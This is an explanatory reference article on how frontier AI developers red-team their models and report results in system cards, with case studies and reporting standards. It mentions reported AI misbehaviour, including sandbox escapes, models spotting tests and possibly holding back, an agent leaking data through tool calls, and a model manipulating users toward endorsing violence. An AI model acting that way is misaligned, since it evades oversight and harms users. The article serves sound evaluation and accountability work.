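# How representative and well documented are red-team evaluations of frontier AI models?

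## What is a red-team evaluation, and how does it reach a system card?

A red-team evaluation is a test in which people or programs deliberately try to make an AI system do harm or break its rules. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, run these tests before release and sometimes afterward. They report the results in a system card (also called a "model card" or "model report"), a document they publish about a model's abilities, risks and tests. People outside the company rarely see more than this. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes many red-team campaigns as private, with only brief summaries in system cards and so little detail on method that hardly anyone could repeat the work.

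The term "red-teaming" has no settled definition. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, defined it as organised testing that looks for weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the developer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) points out that this wording leaves much open, including who besides the developer should take part and how testers should document what they find. In April 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC began work on a specification that will cover definitions, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, but the German standards body DIN still listed it as a planned document in August 2026. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) traces how the term widened from testing a model's security to deliberately provoking any undesired or incorrect response, and *Organization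 Matters* (2025) describes the borders with algorithm auditing and content moderation as increasingly blurred.

The evaluation most similar to red-teaming is the benchmark, a standardised test that gives every model the same fixed set of tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, see adaptability as red-teaming's main advantage. Red-teamers can read a model's answer, change their approach and try again, which lets them search for its worst behaviour. This makes their results harder to compare. Two models that took the same benchmark have scores on one scale, whereas two red-team campaigns may differ in nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues also cite researchers who question whether red-teaming can produce reliable and reproducible results.

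Feffer and colleagues also found that the purpose of an exercise is often vague, which matters because developers pursue at least three different purposes. One is to find problems that nobody had thought of. For example, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that people testing GPT-4o's speech mode found cases in which the model answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. Open-ended instructions suit this purpose because developers cannot write a specific test for a problem they have not thought of.

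Another aim is to learn whether safeguards work. Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to stop harmful use, including trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, account checks and monitoring. Testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators found a class of requests that got past the safeguards against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those safeguards before release.

The remaining aim is to measure dangerous abilities, such as how much a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. The results of such tests depend heavily on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts to bring out what a model can do, because weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish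 a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

These aims call for different set-ups. A test of dangerous ability usually works best with the safeguards off, while a test of safeguards needs them on. A reader who does not know the aim cannot tell whether "we found nothing harmful" describes the model's abilities or its safeguards.

### From war games to language models

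Red-teaming is much older than AI. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to this game. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security in the 1980s, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red-team exercises for AI. OpenAI made preliminary risk assessments of its language model GPT-3 and its programming model Codex, and began bringing in outside testers with DALL-E 2 in 2022. Among the early exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, DeepMind used language models to attack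 its own model Gopher, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack an early Claude and released a dataset of 38,961 attacks. In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

### The steps of a campaign

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) divides a campaign into four steps, from choosing the testers to turning their data into evaluations. There are eight steps if we include the repairs and the published summary, and information can be lost at each one.

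A campaign begins with a choice of harms to test. The developer draws up a threat model, which states who might misuse or attack the system, with what skill and resources, and to what end. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour, but for DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. Ahmad and colleagues write that company staff generally make the first selection, because they know the model and its early results, and that outside testers then sharpen or broaden it. Harms that neither group thinks of go untested. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) finds that the risk domain named in the instructions affects the results of an exercise about as much as the choice of model does, so a low count of harms in a domain partly reflects the instructions.

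Next the developer recruits testers. Internal testers are its own staff; external testers may be outside firms, non-profits, government institutes, hired experts or crowds. In an open call for its Red Teaming Network, OpenAI described moving over several years from internal testing towards groups of outside experts. Testers can miss problems that they don't know how to look for or don't have time to look for. In the cases that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowds with limited time kept to areas where harmful output was easy to produce, and harder areas may have gone untested. Subject experts chose other risks and examined them in more depth. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing is also in English.

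The developer then decides what to give the testers. They may get a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) with all, some or none of the planned safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues note that results from an early version can be obsolete by the time of release, and that even a late pre-release version may lack the policy enforcement and misuse detection that protect the live product. This problem is easy to overlook because the findings remain true of the version tested, even though no customer uses it.

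Red-teamers write attack prompts by hand, use programs to generate them in bulk, or combine the two. Much of the effort goes into jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need to find a new method for each one. Human testers have limited time, while OpenAI reported that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce novel ones that do not work. When testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools, testers can miss harmful actions if they check only the text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passes a test for harmful text because it replies politely, even though it leaks data through a tool call.

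Someone must decide which responses count as harmful. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful response under a stated scoring rule. Suppose testers try each of 100 harmful requests ten times, and 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 20 of the requests. The rate is 4% if the developer counts attempts and 20% if it counts requests that succeeded at least once. A stricter rule that accepts only complete, usable answers could lower both figures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on rates that are not meaningfully comparable.

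Scoring has other limitations too. After a campaign, Ahmad and colleagues explain, the team sorts examples by whether an existing policy covers them. If none does, the team has to decide whether to write a new policy or change the behaviour it wants from the model. Harms that no existing policy covers can therefore be overlooked. As models become more expert, fewer people can judge how dangerous an answer is. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticises exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, which leaves open whether a user could do anything with it. Answering that takes an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI help.

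The next step is to fix the problems the testers found. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each issue, rank it by risk, mitigate it and verify the fix, and they call red-teaming without these steps performative. A fix can also be too narrow, blocking little beyond the prompts in the testers' report.

Retesting should catch that, but whether it does depends on how the retest is designed. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took testers' prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 generate more of them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that offending requests were refused or sufficiently rewritten before they reached the image generator. This kind of test takes little effort to run and repeat, but it has become close to a benchmark. If nobody adapts the attacks to the repaired system, a pass shows that the old attacks and close variants fail, but shows little about new ones.

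Last, the developer summarises the campaign in the system card. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what that summary must contain. Only three of their six cases came with public examples of harmful behaviour, and developers usually disclosed costs for crowdworkers but not for subject experts. Developers have a good reason to withhold some attack methods, since a published jailbreak can help the next attacker. That reason does not seem to apply to the number of testers or the hours they had.

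### Eight facts behind one sentence

A system card might include the sentence "External experts tested the model and found no universal jailbreak." This could describe thirty jailbreak specialists who spent six weeks testing the finished product, or four chemists who spent two afternoons testing an early checkpoint. A reader needs eight facts to tell the difference.

1. The tester. "External" covers a government institute and a paid contractor alike, and an expert in virology may have no skill at getting past safeguards.
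2. The model version, and whether the developer changed it after the test.
3. The safeguards switched on at the time. If account monitoring was off, the testers never had to evade it.
4. The threat model. A search for help with biological weapons reveals little about fraud.
5. The access: a chat window, a programming interface, or something deeper such as a version without refusals.
6. The time each tester had.
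7. The scoring rule, which here includes the meaning of "universal". A method that works on seven requests out of ten might count for one developer and not for another.
8. The number of attempts, and how many times the safeguards failed. "No universal jailbreak" is compatible with dozens of narrow ones.

Most of these appear in some form in the question bank that Feffer and colleagues drew up for planning and reporting such exercises. OpenAI's own list, by Ahmad and colleagues, is shorter. They suggest that a developer might disclose details including the versions tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples, but they don't mention the number of hours or attempts.

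Those omissions matter most for a clean result, meaning a test in which nobody found a harmful output. Bengio and colleagues state that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, because red teams often miss flaws, particularly when their access or resources are limited. They add that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can significantly change the outcome. The instructions arguably belong with the threat model as part of the fourth fact, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* calls an attack success rate uninterpretable without them. A developer that cannot publish the exact wording could still summarize the instructions.

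### Two meanings of "representative"

A red-team test can be representative in two senses. The testers can resemble the people who will attack the system and the users it may affect, and the version tested can resemble the version in use.

A red-team campaign can have representative testers without testing a representative system, and vice versa. Members of the public who try an early checkpoint may resemble ordinary users, but they are testing a version those users will never see. A developer's own security staff can attack the live product, but they may think nothing like a fraudster or a teenager in distress. *Reality Check* (2025) presents public red-teaming, in which ordinary people test a system under controlled conditions, as a complement to expert work that widens the range of risks covered. Ahmad and colleagues say that only the deployed product fully represents the safety profile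 in production, and testing it produces results after users already have access.

A test that differs from real-world use is sometimes more useful to a developer. If testers more skilled than the expected attackers find no problems, weaker attackers using similar methods would probably fail too. But in tests for bias or bad medical advice, skill at attack is a poor substitute for knowing the language or living with the illness. Testers also deliberately use versions without the product's safeguards to estimate the most that the model could do. That estimate can still be too low if the model has not yet had post-training, the later stage that refines its abilities and behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues warn that such models are harder to use and generally do not show the full extent of what they could do.

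## Which models have documented red-team evaluations, and what do the documents leave out?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a new flagship model within a ten-day period in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the companies' own announcements. OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards for theirs, and both had outside organisations test the models before release. The eight facts a reader needs to interpret this testing are much harder to find than evidence that it took place. Some passages supply most of them, while others supply almost none.

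### The newest flagships and their documents

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. It covers both models, has separate parts on their abilities and safeguards, and includes a change log. The log is useful because OpenAI edits its cards. The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company softened its wording on AI self-improvement on launch day. Because of such edits, it helps to note the date of any copy used as a source.

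OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra includes conflicting results from several outside evaluators. On biology, Sequitur Research found large improvements over the previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes with no clear step up, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. On cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed the model at the frontier, while the firm Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the biology tests and held back. That is a guess, and the evaluators may have measured different things. Readers can consider both explanations only because OpenAI published the conflicting results.

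The cards also show that jailbreak findings can go out of date quickly, because a good result for one version of a model evidently does not carry over to the next, even when the two have nearly the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, has a robustness chapter that covers static jailbreak tests, which replay a fixed set of attacks, multi-turn jailbreak tests, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI also described more adaptive work on GPT-6 Astra, including internal and external jailbreak testing, repairs and new rounds of automated attacks, and concluded that the model resisted jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Eleven weeks later, in a passage of the GPT-6.2 card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reported changing both new models' refusals "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

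Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations must apply for access. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three outside testers of the underlying model: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

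Parts of Anthropic's documentation are quite specific. The company ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Using credentials or files from outside the sandbox counted as a failure, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also cautions that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

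thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes another well-described exercise from the system card for the pair. Participants used Mythos 5.2 on two scientific scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. There were 16 participants in each. Thirteen in the first group and fourteen in the second stated that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders also scored the reports, and no report so far has got more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants' statements are only their own estimates, but the passage does give the number of people, the time and part of the scoring rule.

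Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, reported by Help Net Security, needs this kind of detail more. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. The claim could still be true if the new filters are better at telling a harmless biology question from a dangerous one, but weaker filters would also block fewer requests. To know which explanation is right, a reader needs the results of comparable attacks on both versions, including the number of attempts and the number that succeeded.

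Another difficulty, seen in Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon, is that "before release" can refer to more than one date. Google first offered the model to selected cybersecurity experts, and Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* describes the later opening to paying users. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's announcement emphasised its work with the US government on screening and pre-release testing. A test that ended before subscribers got access may have ended after the experts got it. The public also cannot tell from the government's involvement alone what the testers tried or found.

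Meta also publishes model cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns developers' cards into trading cards so that people can compare their safety evidence and spot gaps. It includes Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Glimmer alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model's inclusion shows that it has a card but not that anyone red-teamed it, since a card can consist entirely of benchmark scores.

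When Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) chose documents to compare in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, some companies had released no report for their flagship models, and others had written too little about chemical and biological testing for a comparison to be worthwhile.

### Three accounts, eight facts

Three examples show the difference between a claim and a documented test. The first is from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the predecessors of the November models. In the summary of its cyber evaluations, Anthropic states that it has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The second is from the card for GPT-5.6, in which OpenAI reports that expert humans and external testers looked for gaps using diverse approaches, and that it spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search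 for universal jailbreaks. The third is SecureBio's public summary of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra.

The ratings in the table are interpretations made for this reference. They cover only whether these passages disclose a fact. A fact missing from them may appear elsewhere in the same card or in a longer technical report.

| Fact | Anthropic on jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 | OpenAI on safeguard tests of GPT-5.6 | SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra |
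|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Absent | Partly stated: "expert humans and external testers" | Stated: its own team, including virology experts |
| Model version | Partly stated: product name | Partly stated: product name | Stated: variants of one checkpoint |
| Safeguards on | Partly stated: Fable's filters described in general | Absent | Stated for each variant |
| Threat model | Partly stated: cyber misuse | Partly stated: biology and cybersecurity | Partly stated: biological misuse |
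| Access | Absent | Absent | Stated: included a version without biological safeguards |
| Time | Absent | Partly stated: computing time only | Partly stated: dates, no working hours |
| Scoring rule | Absent: "critical" has no definition here | Absent: "universal" has no definition here | Partly stated: refusal rates and accuracy |
| Attempts and failures | Partly stated: no critical failure, no count of attempts | Absent | Partly stated: percentages, no total for all requests |

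SecureBio had a whole article for one evaluation, while the developers had only a sentence or two for theirs, so the comparison is unequal. Still, many readers will see only those sentences about the testing. Anthropic's wording does not rule out jailbreaks less severe than "critical", and readers have to look beyond the summary to learn who searched and for how long.

OpenAI's figure of 700,000 hours seems more exact, but it measures only computing effort. Each hour is equivalent to one hour on a single Nvidia A100 chip, so one such chip would need about 80 years to do the work. A program can spend many hours on near-copies of one attack, so the number of distinct attacks, and the number that worked, would be more informative.

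According to SecureBio's account, OpenAI gave the group several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra built on the same checkpoint but with different safeguards. Some had all the production safeguards. One had the system-level biological classifiers (separate filters around the model) switched off, leaving only the refusals OpenAI had trained into the model. Another, the "railfree" variant, had no biological safeguards at either level.

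One of SecureBio's tests measures whether an AI agent will help someone evade the screening of DNA synthesis orders. Earlier pre-release models with their classifiers off refused every request in this test. The first pre-release variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with classifiers off refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with production safeguards refused every request throughout.

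GPT-6.2 Astra refused either 2.1% or 100% of requests in the same assessment, depending on which safeguards were on. A reader who didn't know which were on could take either figure as the finding. SecureBio thinks the 2.1% figure matters even though the filters would have caught the requests, because an attacker might get past the filters with a jailbreak and OpenAI might turn them off for trusted users.

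The scoring rule also affects this result. In some responses not counted as refusals, the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. This lowers the immediate danger, but the user may be able to apply the same help to the dangerous sequence. Another evaluator could reasonably have scored those responses as partial refusals and reported more refusals.

The card's remark about "regressions in jailbreak resistance" may refer to the fault SecureBio found or to a different one. The remark doesn't include the tester's name or the size of the drop. SecureBio gave both in its own account, but didn't publish it until December 2, fifteen days after the model's release. People who read only the card on launch day therefore had less information for judging how serious the problem had been.

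SecureBio received access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30, got updated configurations on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13, four days before release. These dates give a rough idea of the time available, but not of how many people worked on the assessment or for how many hours. Much of the work was benchmarking. The part closest to red-teaming was the manual assessment, in which virology experts tried high-risk questions on the model.

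SecureBio says it aims to follow AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for transparent independent assessments, and its full technical report includes a review against that standard. This self-review is weaker than an outside check, but it gives readers a list of requirements to hold SecureBio to, which a developer's one-line summary does not.

### What a reporting standard found

Reed and colleagues more systematically compared three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, a standard for reporting AI evaluations. Version 1 of STREAM covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. Under the standard, reports should state, among other things, what threat a test relates to, how the evaluator graded the answers, which model version was tested and how human experts scored.

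For most of the benchmarks, two of the researchers separately judged whether each criterion was satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three then met to settle disagreements, and took a majority vote in the few cases where they could not agree. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. These steps guard against careless reading, although McCaslin was also the lead author of the standard. STREAM came out after the developers' reports, so the developers could not have written them to fit it.

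STREAM lists 28 criteria, but some are alternatives. For example, one group applies if people graded the answers and another if a model did. The researchers counted 23 in their overall comparison. Of these, 16 were each satisfied at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that were satisfied in full. No report satisfied any of the other seven, even in part.

That total combines the best parts of all three documents, and every individual evaluation met fewer criteria. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one laboratory-protocol benchmark, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The highest count for any benchmark in the Claude report was 11 of 23, and in the Gemini report it was 5 of 19. The variation within the o3 report suggests that some of the gaps came from inconsistency, since OpenAI evidently knew how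 to document a benchmark more fully.

Some of the seven unmet criteria matter a good deal for interpreting the results. None of the reports gave an example benchmark question, full elicitation details, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have to abandon its conclusion about the model's abilities.

Reed and colleagues give three examples of how an omission can mislead. In one, the Gemini report compared the new model with older Gemini models but not with human experts, so readers could see that the scores had risen but not whether they had reached a worrying level. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests, and its scores were plausibly within the margin of error of theirs on the other three. One of these comparisons is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the test.

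The second example shows how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for solutions to problems in laboratory protocols, using a version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires identifying every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling, so that a real improvement looked like no change. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but only readers who knew the test well would have seen why that mattered.

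The third is a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge in the Claude report. The report includes no sample question, so a reader cannot tell whether the set tested recall of facts or ability to plan, and a high score would mean different things in each case.

The reports are from 2025, and the researchers chose them partly because they were among the most detailed at the time, so these findings do not describe the whole industry or the cards of late 2026. STREAM v1 also does not cover red-team evaluations or uplift trials. Developers probably do not document their red-teaming more fully than their benchmarks, which are easier to describe.

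Much of STREAM would transfer to red-teaming. It already asks for five of the eight facts in some form: the model version, the safeguards active during testing, the threat model, the scoring method, and the number of test items and runs. It does not ask who attacked the model, what access they had or how long they worked, because a benchmark has no attacker. Its only question about time is how long the developer had to interpret the results before deployment. A red-team version would need to ask for the three missing facts, which short summaries also tend to leave vague.

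### Thresholds and the evidence for them

Developers also make promises in their safety frameworks, which define dangerous levels of ability and the protections each level requires. The public can see in a card whether the developer applied its own framework, and red-team results are part of the evidence.

OpenAI organizes the GPT-6.2 card around the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The evaluations for "High" and "Critical" biological abilities have separate headings, so readers can see which tests inform which decision. According to thezvi, OpenAI concluded that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, and that GPT-6.2 Astra also meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. These conclusions are inconvenient for OpenAI, which makes them somewhat more credible than a finding that no threshold applied.

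Negative findings need more support. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, which would require it to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but said it was somewhat uncertain about this.

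Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for the 5.2 models. thezvi agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher score would have changed it. None of the three 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues studied met the equivalent STREAM criterion either. Anthropic could describe beforehand the kinds of result that would change its mind. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is fixed or rises with the scores. This need not be a single cut-off, and there are fair arguments against one, since a judgement based on many kinds of evidence does not reduce to one number and a published cut-off might tempt people to tune a model to stay just below it.

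A second dispute is about which model the evidence describes, so a reader told only that "METR tested the model" could not follow it. thezvi rejects Anthropic's conclusion on a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research, and cites METR's estimate that AI makes this research at Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, possibly up to three times. But the estimate refers to an internal system called Model 4, whereas Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. METR's own pre-release test used an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. thezvi considers the models close enough for the objection to stand.

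The evidence for a claim in a card may also be in another document. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and referred readers to its August 2026 *Risk Report* for the reasoning. The report sets out the argument claim by claim and lists its limitations, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report is fuller than most cards could be, but a reader who checks only the card could wrongly conclude that Anthropic gave no argument.

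### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have several good reasons to keep parts of a red-team evaluation private, but the reasons do not cover all eight facts equally.

The strongest reason for withholding details is that some test material is dangerous in itself. A successful attack on a biology safeguard may produce instructions that nobody should publish, and a detailed marking scheme can reveal what a correct answer would contain. This danger justifies withholding prompts, outputs, parts of the scoring rule and the more specific parts of a threat model. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can usually redact the sensitive parts of an example and still show what kind of task it was, as OpenAI has done. The danger does not justify hiding the testers' field of expertise, the model version or the number of attempts.

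Publishing details can also help the next attacker, even where the content is harmless, which is a separate reason to withhold them. This reason applies most strongly to the safeguards and to any method that still works, and it weakens once the developer has repaired the fault. SecureBio named the missing layer of refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra and gave the failure rate after OpenAI had supplied a fix, without giving readers a working attack. A developer could likewise publish the result once the repair is complete. If a fault can't be completely repaired, the developer can reasonably keep the method private for longer.

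Contamination is a problem mainly for tests with fixed questions. If the questions become public, they may end up in the training data of later models, whose scores will then overstate their abilities or their safety. The same could happen to a collection of jailbreaks that a developer reuses to test each new version. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example, which keeps most of the benefit of a private test. Developers don't need to withhold any of the eight facts to prevent contamination, except where the scoring rule contains the answers.

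Trade secrecy is the broadest reason for leaving details out, and the hardest for an outsider to check. A company may not want competitors to learn how it trained a checkpoint, how it gets the best performance from a model or how its monitoring works. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe defences against distillation, in which someone trains another model on the outputs of theirs, so they have an interest in keeping some monitoring methods secret. But a developer can identify a checkpoint by a date or label without explaining how it was trained, and can state that account monitoring was on without describing the software.

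A third party can confirm details that are too sensitive to publish. Under STREAM, a report can still get credit for an omitted element if the developer gives sensitivity as the reason and a third party attests to the missing material. Developers already share more with some outside bodies, including government institutes, than they publish. Anthropic lists "redaction scope and transparency" among the policy changes covered in its August 2026 risk report. An attestation is better than an unexplained gap, but its reliability depends on the third party's access and independence.

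These reasons do little to justify leaving out the testers' working hours or the total number of attempts. Developers already choose to publish some comparable figures, such as OpenAI's GPU hours and the 16-hour limit in Anthropic's exercise. "One attempt" is hard to define in a long conversation where a tester keeps changing approach, but a developer could report conversations or hours instead and say which it had counted.

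Companies may withhold red-team results more to protect their reputations than for security reasons. A company that reports 40 successful jailbreaks in 10,000 attempts risks headlines about the 40, which a competitor can avoid by reporting only "extensive testing." The more open company looks worse even if its model is safer, and this will continue as long as disclosure is voluntary.

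## Who carries out the tests, and who pays for them?

Developers' own staff carry out most of the evaluations in system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. About 166 had an outside evaluator, or just over two per card on average.

There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones appear in different developers' cards. Their money comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and some receive funding from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The mapping shows significantly more clustering than would appear if funders had picked evaluators at random. Evaluators who look independent of each other may therefore share a funder, and a change in one foundation's priorities could affect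 several of them at once. The clustering doesn't show that any funder influenced a result.

A government institute can test a model with benchmarks that a philanthropic foundation paid for. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reported that the UK and US government institutes had used benchmarks it funded to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. The same foundation also funds Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from it of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026.

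The 68% figure covers every kind of evaluation, from benchmarks to jailbreak campaigns, so the internal share of red-teaming alone could be higher or lower. It also gives a benchmark that ran overnight the same weight as a campaign that took weeks. Some evaluations mix internal and external work, such as OpenAI's use of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test on o3, and the internal share depends on how they are classified.

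The mapping also covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Undisclosed payments from developers would make the outside evaluators less independent than they look. For some harms, there are probably also outside tests that no developer cited, so more of this work exists than the cards show. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources on subjects such as bias and privacy, and found the developers' own reporting sparse and often superficial.

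### What each kind of tester is for

"External" testers can do quite different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes three. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own tests by rerunning them, reviewing the methods or examining the reasoning from results to safety claims. In robustness work, they apply their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide the developer with expertise or extra staff. A chemist whom a developer hires to fill a gap in its own team falls into this third group, and provides a much less independent check than readers might expect from the word "external".

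Company staff know the model best and can test it throughout development. They can also run searches on a scale that outsiders could hardly afford, such as OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours on GPT-5.6. Critics usually object that companies are judging their own work. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, warned that companies that write and grade their own tests can produce biased results.

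Specialist firms and non-profits mostly focus on particular risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among a small number of private evaluators. METR studies how well models work on their own and whether they could escape human control. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, SecureBio tests for biological risks and Irregular tests for cybersecurity risks. Gray Swan, another firm, runs public contests to jailbreak models.

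Work by such groups can lead a developer to add its own tests. According to the charity adviser Founders Pledge, the non-profit FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when someone made it directly. Google responded by writing its own manipulation tests, and Gemini's compliance rate on such requests fell by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge wrote this to explain a grant to FAR.AI, so it had a reason to present the work favourably.

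Government institutes, the best known of which are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can draw on classified knowledge of threats. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a joint network of governments, lists ten members in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described two forms of expert red-teaming. Testers either work through the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explore how far the model can get. This takes so much labour that AISI usually tested each scenario only once. It planned to keep full expert red-teaming for cases where quicker tests had already raised concern.

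Developers also hire experts individually, mainly for subjects like biology where their own staff may not be able to judge an answer. These experts usually follow the developer's plan. Crowds add numbers and variety. Some crowd testers are paid, like the crowdworkers who attacked an early Claude, and others volunteer, like many of the hackers at DEF CON.

A last group of researchers tests models without the developer's invitation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), citing earlier studies, notes that researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Without protections, the testers most independent of a developer are also the easiest for it to exclude. Software security has bounties and legal protections for people who report faults, and the speakers at the 2024 workshop wanted similar protections for AI.

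### How an evaluator can come to depend on a developer

The developer usually decides whether an outside test happens. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 25% for its commitments on replication by third parties. OpenAI had promised to work with outside evaluators only if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum's report also leaves the timing and depth of outside assessments to developers.

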